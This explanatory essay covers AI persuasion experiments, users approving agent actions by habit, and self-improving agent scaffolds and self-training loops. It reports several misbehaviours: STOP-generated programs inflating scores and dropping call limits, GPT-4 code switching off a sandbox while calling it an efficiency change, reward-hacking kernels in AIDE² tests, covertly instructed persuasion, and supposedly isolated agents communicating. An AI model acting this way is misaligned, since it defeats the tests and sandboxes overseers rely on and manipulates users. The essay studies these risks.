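People run code from a chat far more often than they take paid work from one. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that about 55% also used conversational AI for coding. Half of the respondents found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

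A program that someone pastes from a chat and runs can do whatever that person's computer allows. It could be an agent loop, since the core of mini-swe-agent is only about 100 lines long. Pasting and running such a program once, with access to a model, would turn the chat into an agent.

People advised by a language model can do much worse than the model does alone. Nature Asia (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which members of the public worked through medical scenarios, some with help from a language model. Working alone, the models identified relevant conditions in about 95% of cases. People using the same models identified them in less than 35%, no better than people who consulted any source they liked. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers.

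That trial used models from 2024. A newer model might ask better questions, but it would still depend on what the person chose to mention and how well they followed the advice.

### Persuasion in a conversation meant to persuade

To act through people, a model would also have to persuade them, and current models are very good at persuading people in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The AI systems included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which also accept images, but the conversations were entirely text.

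The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control chat did. Every group of people did worse:

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
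| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a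 partner's claims were false.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reported an earlier pair of experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. Those experiments found no correlation between how much the AI changed people's attitudes and how much it changed their behaviour.

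When Hackenburg and colleagues reached some participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on whether people gave again about four and a half months later.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

Those participants had agreed to a conversation about a set topic, and it lasted 14 minutes in a typical case. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. (Sonnet 5 also accepts images, but the persuasion consisted of sentences in the chatbot's replies.)

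For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was supposed to bring up the subject only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

Velez and colleagues then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. The single open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was just large enough to detect, at about a tenth the size of the open one.

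The covert chatbot was limited partly by how rarely it had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But people who did receive the arguments changed their views only about a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation. A typical covert mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 words on the subject in the open chat.

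The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The researchers deliberately kept their instructions mild, and a company could push harder, for example by training a model to persuade. But the researchers also chose a subject on which they expected opinions to be easy to change, and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, so ordinary use would probably offer fewer chances to persuade.

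In both studies, the researchers told the models to persuade, so the results measure what a model can do through a chat window but not whether it would try without being told to.

### What the window does limit

A chat window mainly limits the number of steps a model can take. If a person needs one minute to copy a command, run it and paste back the result, DeepSeek V4 Pro's typical successful run of 147 steps would take almost two and a half hours. GLM-5.1's 6,000 tool calls on the vector database would take 100 hours. Hardly anyone would do that much copying. Waiting for a person can also make a task impossible, as it did when GPT-4's last CAPTCHA expired. However, a chat window doesn't slow down the model's writing, which gave the model its advantage over the debaters.

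A chat window also makes secrecy harder, because everything the model writes appears on somebody's screen. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by sending a chatbot the same prompts over time and comparing the answers. But people can read a reply without noticing what is wrong with it, as the false claims in the debates showed.

Finally, the model needs a willing person. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, another page on the book's website, argues that this is a weak barrier because an AI could pay, blackmail, trick or simply ask people for help. Its examples include users who demanded GPT-4o back when OpenAI withdrew it, and a language model that drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist. The page notes that neither model was trying to do this, so the examples show that generated text can lead many people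 to act, but not that a model can deliberately direct them.

A model in a plain chat window can't pay anyone or write to anyone first, but a great many people write to it. If 500 million people used a chatbot in a week and one in a million would do something rash at its suggestion, that would be 500 people. They would be hard to organise, because a plan that needed several of them would work only if the model came up with the same plan separately in each conversation, or if the people found one another.

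All these limits depend on the chat window being the model's only connection to the outside world. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another during an evaluation in July 2026. The incident is a good reason to test isolation before relying on it, though it isn't evidence that a model could escape from a plain chat, because those agents had tools.

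### When people approve by habit

Using an agent that asks before every action is much like using a chat window, since nothing happens until the user agrees. Approving an action takes one keystroke, though, which is less effort than copying a command out of a chat. Data on approvals therefore show how much checking people do when they don't have to copy commands themselves.

Permission requests do very little to stop dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests. Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so that figure doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous one. To test this, Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that had no effect if approved. Only 13.6% of the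 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

LeCun's formula for errors in a long run also gives the chance that a user misses every dangerous command in a plan. If a plan contains five, a user who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands will miss all five 48% of the time, and a user who catches 5% will miss them all 77% of the time. The formula treats each decision as independent, but a user who has stopped reading will probably miss all five, so the real chance may be higher.

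Anthropic was arguing for a product change, and the testers weren't protecting their own files, so they may have been less careful than real users. But in the developer survey, too, 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The share was only slightly lower among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) than among everyone else (67%). Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each developer used agents.

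People also seem to check less as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes from AI agents during 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved enough to justify some of the extra approvals, but Yu and colleagues think habit is the better explanation because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of growing trust.

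This inattention sometimes causes damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request gave too little information. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run.

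Products are now removing the person from many of these decisions. In Anthropic's auto mode, a second program checks each action and blocks the risky ones. Auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and in August 2026 it became the default for most individual subscribers to Claude Code. It filters better than a tired person, at least for commands like these, but the agent usually acts without anyone's approval.

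People haven't stopped supervising altogether. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. When Claude Code presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time. This partly supports Karnofsky's hope that people would examine a plan before carrying it out. It doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's doubt about whether they could judge the plan, because users may reject one for being inconvenient, and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous requests tested only commands.

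## Whether a model with fixed weights can improve the software around it

An agent that runs commands without waiting for approval can also edit the files that make up its own scaffold. Several research groups have built systems that do this over and over while the model's weights stay the same. The details vary, but the basic cycle looks like this:

```
best = starting scaffold
repeat:
    candidate = edit(best)       # a language model writes the change
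    score = test(candidate)      # run the new scaffold on a set of tasks
    if score beats the best score so far:
        best = candidate
```

If the agent that repaired the median function wrote itself a faster test tool, the software would run the changed agent on, say, 50 bugs and keep the tool if the agent fixed more than before.

In this cycle, people choose the tasks, the scoring rule and the rule for keeping a change, and leave only the edits to the agent. A rising score shows that the agent has got better at those tasks, but the improvement is recursive only if the `edit` step also gets better.

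### Improving the improver

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program that they call an improver. It takes a program s, a function u that scores programs, and a language model L, and returns another program that is ideally better:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

The first improver simply asked the model for several new versions of s and returned the one with the highest score. But an improver is a program too, so the researchers could give it its own code to work on. They scored each improver by the average quality of the programs it produced on a set of tasks D:

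û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

Each round then used the current improver to write the next one:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

In the main task, a program had to predict the labels of ten-bit strings after seeing labeled examples. Each label depends on whether a hidden subset of the positions contains an odd or even number of ones, and some of the example labels are wrong. Over three rounds, average performance on fresh examples rose with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5 and the open-weight model Mixtral. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them badly, and only 3 of its 25 runs gained 3% or more. All three models took in and produced only text.

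GPT-4 proposed several known search methods, such as keeping a list of the best attempts and building on all of them. Some of its scaffolds resembled ones that researchers published only after its training data ended. Zelikman and colleagues also tested one improved version of the improver on five new tasks, and it beat the original on all of them. On a set of logic puzzles, programs written by the original scored 21%, and those written by the improved version scored 75%. On a problem about assigning facilities to locations, the scores were 21% and 22%.

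These were small algorithmic tasks, and the researchers didn't think the resulting scaffolds were better than ones that experts build by hand.

### Coding agents that edit their own code

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) applied the idea to SICA, a full coding agent that could open files, run shell commands and hand parts of a job to other agents. After each round of tests, the best version so far read the records of all earlier versions, picked an improvement and edited the agent's code to make the next version. Most of the system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also accepts images, but the agent worked on code and text.

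The researchers defined "best" with a formula that combines the score on a task with the money and time it took:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

Running out of time halved the agent's result. The tests included 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, on which the agent's success rate rose from 17% to 53% after 14 rounds. The full run of 15 rounds cost about $7,000.

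The agent improved unevenly, scoring 47% after the ninth round, 27% after the thirteenth and 53% after the fourteenth. With 50 tasks, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. The overall rise is too large to be chance, but many of the smaller changes could be.

The starting score was also artificially low. SICA stopped each attempt after five minutes, and its first version could edit a file only by rewriting the whole file. SICA soon built tools that changed only the relevant lines. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that much of the early gain came from such speed-ups, which would matter less with a longer time limit. In a separate run on competition mathematics and difficult science questions, SICA improved very little. Its underlying reasoning model already did well on those questions on its own, and some of the added steps may have interrupted its reasoning.

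SICA also needed a capable model to do the editing. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports that in preliminary experiments, gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's text-only model, wasn't powerful enough to drive SICA's self-improvement step. A weaker model may need more guidance than SICA provided. SICA instructed the model to "make the coding agent system better at writing code" and suggested some directions, but didn't warn it what to avoid.

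Robeyns and colleagues struggled to get original ideas from the model. Early ideas tended to shape later ones, so a poor start, such as too much focus on caching open files, could spoil much of a run. An obvious response is to keep older versions and sometimes build on them instead of on the current best one.

The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that improves its own code while the model's weights stay fixed. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely practical, so this system tests each change instead. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks some as parents, and has each parent edit its own code to produce a new agent. The archive lets several lines of descent continue in parallel.

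The agents could edit their own code but not the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, which the researchers had fixed. The researchers also chose the test. According to *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the test used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, half from the web framework Django and half from the documentation tool Sphinx. An agent could do well on such a test by adapting to the conventions of those two projects. To prevent this, the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions discourage changes that help only with particular tasks.

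### Eight days without supervision

The company Weco AI announced AIDE² in July 2026. Its agent does AI research tasks, such as training a model to score well in a competition, by writing many versions of a program and building on the good ones. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which AIDE² worked on this agent's code for eight days without human help.

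AIDE² has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, an agent a works on each of T tasks with a fixed budget. It can see a public score for each program it writes, and at the end it submits one program, x̂ₜ. Software then scores that program on private data, and the average becomes the agent's grade:

g(a) = (1/T) Σ rₜ(x̂ₜ)

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, and rewrites the best one. AIDE² keeps the rewrite only if its grade is higher. The budget includes the cost of running the model, so a new version can't get a higher grade just by spending more. The inner agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the outer one on Claude Opus 4.7. Both models also accept images, but here they edited code.

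In one complete run, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two other complete runs kept two and four rewrites.

The highest of many noisy grades tends to be a lucky one, so the results on four tests not used in the selection matter more. Higher scores are better on all four.

| Test | What the agent works on | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's human-built agent |
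|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Programming contests | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench | Machine learning competitions | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench | Machine learning research code | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 | A weather-forecasting program | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

On every test, the final agent beat the simple agent that AIDE² started from. Its lead over the human-built agent is less impressive. The two nearly tied on FML-Bench, and the human-built agent was a weak baseline on ALE-Bench, where it did no better than the starting agent.

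Most of the changes affected search and memory. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring program, so it could spend nearly a whole run refining one idea. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. It favours those that have done well but keeps trying the others. The starting agent also put its entire history into each prompt, while the final one uses a short summary. By the end of a run, this made a typical prompt about 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench, which left more money for further attempts.

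These changes also helped other models. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the final scaffold, while Anthropic's much more expensive Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the starting one. But on MLE-Bench, the final scaffold made almost no difference to Fable 5's performance.

The weather result is the hardest for Sutton to explain. None of the tasks used for selection involved weather or physics, yet the rewritten scaffold found a good solution in all three runs, while the starting scaffold did so in at most one. A change stored as code therefore helped with an unfamiliar problem, though both the scaffold and the problem were software, which makes this case very different from Javed's drone that steers by echo.

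### Whether the improved agents were better improvers

The Innermost Loop's newsletter *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) presented AIDE² as the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement. Whether that description fits depends on what "recursive" means. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. But Weco's human-built agent did the editing throughout the eight days, and the improved agent never replaced it in that role.

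| System | What people fixed | What made the edits | Evidence of a better improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Tasks, scoring and number of rounds | The latest improver | Better at improving small programs, including on new tasks |
| SICA | Tasks and the formula for score, cost and time | The best agent so far | Inferred from its coding scores |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tasks, choice of parents and archive rules | An agent from the archive | Inferred from its coding scores |
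| AIDE² | Tasks, budgets, grading and the rule for keeping changes | Weco's human-built agent | A separate test, with no clear result |

STOP comes closest to measuring whether a program gets better at improving itself, because it scores a program by how well it improves other programs. But Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can get better at the test tasks without getting better at rewriting itself. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine rely on the assumption that an agent that is better at fixing software will also be better at editing agents. This is plausible because both are coding, but choosing a good change is a different skill from writing it correctly, and SICA had trouble choosing good changes.

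Srikanth and colleagues tested the question in what they call an ignition test. They took the agent that AIDE² had reached by step 47 and had two editors modify copies of it. One editor was that same agent, and the other was Weco's human-built agent. Each did three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved editor and 0.782 for the human-built one. The self-improved editor got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the human-built one took about 40, but three runs each are too few to rule out luck. More runs would have been too expensive.

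The test suggests that AIDE² had produced an editor about as good as the one that made it, which is an achievement given how simple the starting agent was. An equally good editor would keep improvement going without speeding it up. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of AIDE² and similar research agents, concludes that none yet has a complete mechanism for turning progress on research tasks into a better way of improving.

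People also still set the direction. In Der Spiegel (2026), a researcher named Yang says that humans decide which part of the code an AI should improve. AIDE² has more freedom, since it chose whether to work on search, memory or error handling. But Weco decided that it should work on a research agent and what would count as a better one.

### Higher scores without better work

Yang also says that AI isn't good enough at judging its own results. These systems avoid the problem by using tests that people wrote, but they can then exploit those tests.

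In an early version of STOP's puzzle, some programs scored an accuracy of more than 1,000%. The scoring code counted matches between predictions and correct labels, then divided by the number of examples. A program could inflate this score by returning its predictions in an unexpected shape. For example, if the predictions form a column and the labels a row, the software compares every prediction with every label. With 30 examples, that makes 900 comparisons, and if half of them match, the "accuracy" is 450/30, or 1,500%. These programs were no better at the puzzle, but a loop that selects for the highest score would keep them.

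STOP also limited how often an improver could call the model. When the software didn't strictly enforce these limits, most programs followed them at first, but those that ignored them scored higher, so the loop selected them. Sometimes the model dropped the limits while "simplifying" the code. The loop can favor such programs without any intention to cheat, as long as a few edits happen to remove a restriction that lowers the score.

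The researchers then measured how often the models would switch off a sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code. GPT-4 wrote code that appeared to avoid the sandbox in 42 of 10,000 attempts, and GPT-3.5 did so in 12. A comment telling the model not to change the setting didn't make this less common. The generated code typically described the change as a way to improve efficiency.

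Even a scoring formula that works as intended can reward the wrong thing. Under SICA's formula, an agent that gave up on a problem immediately and spent nothing would get 0.5, about the same as an agent that solved it after spending $10 and almost five minutes. SICA doesn't seem to have exploited this, since its success rate rose while its average cost and time fell only slightly.

AIDE²'s main defence is the private grade. About a quarter of the rewrites it graded and rejected over three runs had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a system that relied on that score might have kept them. The private grade was hidden from the agent under test but not from the agent that wrote the rewrites, so the outer loop could still have adapted to it. The four outside tests are a better check for such adaptation.

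Srikanth and colleagues also measured cheating on a kind of task that AIDE² had never used. The agents had to speed up small programs for graphics chips, called kernels, and saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into real training programs. They counted a case as reward hacking if a kernel seemed faster in isolation but crashed in real use or kept less than half of its speed-up. The rate fell from 55% with the starting agent to 32% with the final one, against 39% for Weco's human-built agent. (The newsletter had given figures of 63% and 34% in July.)

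The final agent cheated in about 12 of the 38 cases and the human-built one in about 15, too small a difference to mean much. The fall from 21 cases to 12 is more convincing, but the researchers don't know which rewrite caused it. One possible cause is a new line in the prompt that reminds the model about the private data and asks for solutions that will generalise.

One of the final agent's changes affected its scoring. The scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the agent added a patch to stop this. Srikanth and colleagues note that it repaired the flaw instead of exploiting it. The patch seems harmless, but it means that an agent's code could change how the software scored it, and a less helpful patch might have raised the score just as much.

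### The limit that fixed weights may set

All these systems keep the same model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) makes a three-part argument about how far such systems could improve.

They start with an agent that keeps revising its work. Let V be the quality of a draft on a scale from 0 to 1, z₀ the first draft, and ηₜ the gain in round t. The gains can't add up to more than the room that was left at the start:

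Σ ηₜ ≤ 1 − V(z₀)

If the maximum score is 1 and the first draft scores 0.6, at most eight later rounds can gain 0.05 or more. The same reasoning applies to a lower ceiling. If the agent can reach only a fixed set of changes, and the best of them leads to a quality of B, its gains must shrink towards zero as it approaches B.

Second, a new scaffold may raise B. Suppose a test sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the code, so the agent can't tell whether its repairs work. The agent writes a script that runs the test in isolation and saves the script for later rounds. It can now check repairs it couldn't check before, though its weights haven't changed.

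The weights set a limit that no scaffold can pass. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call this limit V*(W), where W is the weights. Suppose the current scaffold can reach 0.70, a new tool would raise that to 0.85, and the limit is 0.90. The agent might level off near 0.70, jump after it builds the tool, and level off again. Someone who watched only the first stage would wrongly conclude that the agent had finished improving.

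The conclusion depends on two assumptions:

1. Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes that the agent can reach, without any change to the weights.
2. There is a best quality V*(W) that the agent can't exceed with any scaffold the model is able to build.

The researchers had a computer check the algebra, but a proof can't settle either assumption, and nobody has measured them. AIDE² is consistent with the first assumption, because Gemini 3 Flash outperformed a much stronger model when given a new scaffold. This evidence isn't decisive, because the new scaffold may have found the same solutions sooner rather than reaching new ones, and a test with a fixed budget can't distinguish the two.

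The second assumption is harder to evaluate. A model in a loop can run any program, as Schuurmans's work showed, so its scaffold could include programs that do things the model can't. For example, a model that plays chess badly might write a strong chess engine. The limit therefore depends on what software the model can write, and could be far above anything it does today. SICA's poor results on mathematics questions and Fable 5's lack of improvement on MLE-Bench may indicate a limit, or those tests may have left little room to improve. The assumption also stops applying once the scaffold starts a training run that changes the weights, as in systems that train on data they generate.

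If the first assumption is right, an agent could become more capable between safety tests by rewriting its own tools. Developers already test their models with good scaffolds, but they mostly schedule new tests around training, for instance after a training run, so these changes might not trigger another test. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore want auditors to track changes to the scaffold as well as to the weights.

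### What 1,650 runs could and couldn't test

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also ran an experiment with mini-swe-agent on 55 real software issues, allowing up to four rounds of repair per run. They compared two Claude models, Sonnet and the weaker Haiku 4.5, and three kinds of feedback between rounds: none, the previous repair, or the previous repair with a list of the tests that still failed. They ran each combination of issue, model and feedback five times, for a total of 1,650 runs. Both models accept images, but the tasks were text.

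The choice of model mattered most. Sonnet solved 85–89% of tasks and Haiku 44–49%, counting a task as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. The kind of feedback made no detectable difference, though the experiment was too small to detect a modest one. After the first round, the average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029 for Sonnet, and from 0.097 to 0.036 and then 0.033 for Haiku.

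If the argument is right, gains should shrink like this with a fixed scaffold, but the decline could have another cause. The loop stopped working on a task once the task passed, so solved tasks contributed gains of zero and only the harder ones remained. The researchers found a similar pattern in 401 real programming sessions with AI, where the amount of changed code usually fell from one commit (a saved set of changes) to the next. It also fell in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools existed. People often make big changes first and small corrections later, whether or not they are near any limit.

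Apart from the feedback, the scaffold was the same in every run, so the experiment couldn't test whether a better scaffold raises the best performance possible.

Before relying on their automatic scoring software, the researchers tested it on 50 repairs they already knew to be correct, and it rejected 23. They fixed the main causes and chose a new set of tasks. A self-improving agent using the original scorer would have discarded many good changes, and might have kept others that scored well only because of the scorer's faults.

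The experiment that would test their argument keeps the model fixed and changes only the scaffold. They have proposed it but haven't run it. It has four levels:

- **S0:** the agent has no tools.
- **S1:** it can run tests.
- **S2:** it can also search the code.
- **S3:** it can also write new tools and keep them for later rounds.

The researchers would use the same tasks at every level and run every round, even after a success. They would record the gain per round and the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. The second measure helps to separate new abilities from faster use of old ones. If S2 solves in five attempts tasks that S1 needs fifty to solve, the scaffold has made the agent more efficient. If S1 never solves them, however many attempts it gets, the scaffold has probably extended what the agent can do.

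They predict that S0, S1 and S2 will each plateau, with higher levels solving more tasks, and that only S3 can start improving again after a plateau within the same run. If all four levels solved the same tasks, their first assumption would fail for these scaffolds, and an auditor would have missed nothing by checking only the weights.

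## Whether a model can improve its own weights

An agent that rewrites its scaffold still sends every prompt to the same model. Improving the model itself means changing its weights, usually by training. The model can write its own training examples, but something has to select the ones worth training on.

### Training on solutions that reach the right answer

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the loop that much later work builds on. It used GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion weights, and sets of problems with known answers.

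1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem.
2. Software discards every attempt whose answer doesn't match the known one.
3. For each problem that it got wrong, the model sees the right answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it.
4. The researchers train the model on all the reasoning that ended in a right answer, leaving out the hints, and the trained model starts the next round.

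Each round of training starts again from the original weights, so gains pass from one round to the next through the collected solutions.

On addition, GPT-J at first got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, then 32% after one round. After 16 rounds, it scored 89.5% on sums of one to five digits. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday life, the loop raised GPT-J's score from 36.6% to 72.5%. GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after training on the answers alone. GPT-J improved much less on school maths problems, from 3.1% to 10.7% after 46 rounds.

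The loop can't start unless the model already solves some problems, and GPT-2 solved too few even when the problems were simple addition. The loop also stalls when the model stops solving new problems, because failed attempts contribute nothing to the training. The hints in the third step were supposed to get around this. They sped up learning on addition problems but added only 0.6 points in school maths.

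### What a faulty verifier lets through

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems and solves 300. A perfect verifier keeps those 300 solutions and throws away the rest. A verifier that also accepts 10% of the wrong ones adds 70 bad solutions, so 19% of the training data is wrong. More generally, if the model solves a share p of the problems and the verifier accepts a share a of the wrong solutions, the share of bad training data is

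a(1 − p) / (p + a(1 − p))

The same verifier does far more damage on hard problems, because there are more wrong solutions for it to accept:

| Problems solved out of 1,000 | Good solutions kept | Bad solutions kept | Share of training data that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 800 | 20 | 2% |
| 300 | 300 | 70 | 19% |
| 50 | 50 | 95 | 66% |

Having 66% of the solutions wrong is still better than training without a verifier, where 95% would be wrong. But a model has the most to learn from problems it rarely solves, and a small flaw in the verifier matters most on those problems.

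STaR's check on five-choice questions could let bad reasoning through. A model that guesses will pick the right answer about 20% of the time, and the software then keeps whatever reasoning came before it. Zelikman and colleagues found kept solutions that asserted what they were supposed to prove. When they made the model's output more random to collect more solutions, the trained models got worse, because more of the right answers came from bad reasoning. The check was more reliable for addition, since a mistake in the working nearly always produces a wrong total.

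The formula also treats the verifier's mistakes as random, but real ones often aren't. A test suite that has no test for an empty list will pass otherwise correct programs that crash on one. A model trained on those programs may learn to make that mistake consistently.

### Two early warnings about training without a verifier

If a model could reliably judge its own answers, it wouldn't need an outside verifier. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking GPT-4 to review its answers to school maths problems and fix any mistakes. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after a second, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. When the researchers used the known answers to stop it from revising correct work, accuracy rose to 97.5%.

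This experiment didn't change any weights, but it supports Kambhampati's early doubt that a model could grade its own training data. The result is now mostly of historical interest because reasoning models, which were trained with outside checkers, often catch their own mistakes.

The second warning concerned models trained on their predecessors' text without any selection. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text written by the one before it. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced text that early ones would almost never have written. Given the start of a passage about medieval architecture, the ninth-generation model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

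In that experiment, each generation's text replaced the last. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round, the damage was much smaller. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens if developers keep all the real data and add each new batch of generated text to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so the ninth model has nine times the error of the first. When the data accumulates, the error is at most

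1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times that of the first model, however many generations follow. Experiments with language models showed the same contrast.

Developers who keep their original data therefore have little reason to fear collapse. But keeping that data only prevents decline. Zenil's argument about pure self-imitation implies that a model needs some further signal to improve.

### Problems that the model sets for itself

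STaR depended on people for both the problems and the answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, replaced them with a model that writes its own programming puzzles and a Python interpreter that works out the answers. Suppose the model writes this function:

```
def f(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[len(numbers) // 2]
```

The system can turn `f` into three kinds of puzzle. The model may have to predict what `f` returns for 1, 2, 3, 4, find an input for which it returns 3, or write the function from a description and some examples of its inputs and outputs. `f` is the faulty median function from the failing test, but the fault doesn't matter here because the right answer to the first puzzle is whatever Python gets when it runs the function, which is 3.

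One model both sets and solves the puzzles, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. A solution scores 1 if Python confirms it. If s is the share of attempts that solve a puzzle, the reward for setting it is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and otherwise r = 1 − s

A puzzle earns no reward if the model always or never solves it. Otherwise, the formula gives the highest rewards to puzzles the model rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A puzzle that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one it solves half the time earns 0.5.

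The system started with only one example, a function that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the scores of a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights from 56.6% to 61.6% on standard coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics, which it had never practised. Its combined average was 50.4%, while the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems chosen by people, averaged 48.6%.

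Larger models improved more. Versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On puzzles like those they had trained on, the smallest version seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the other two were still improving.

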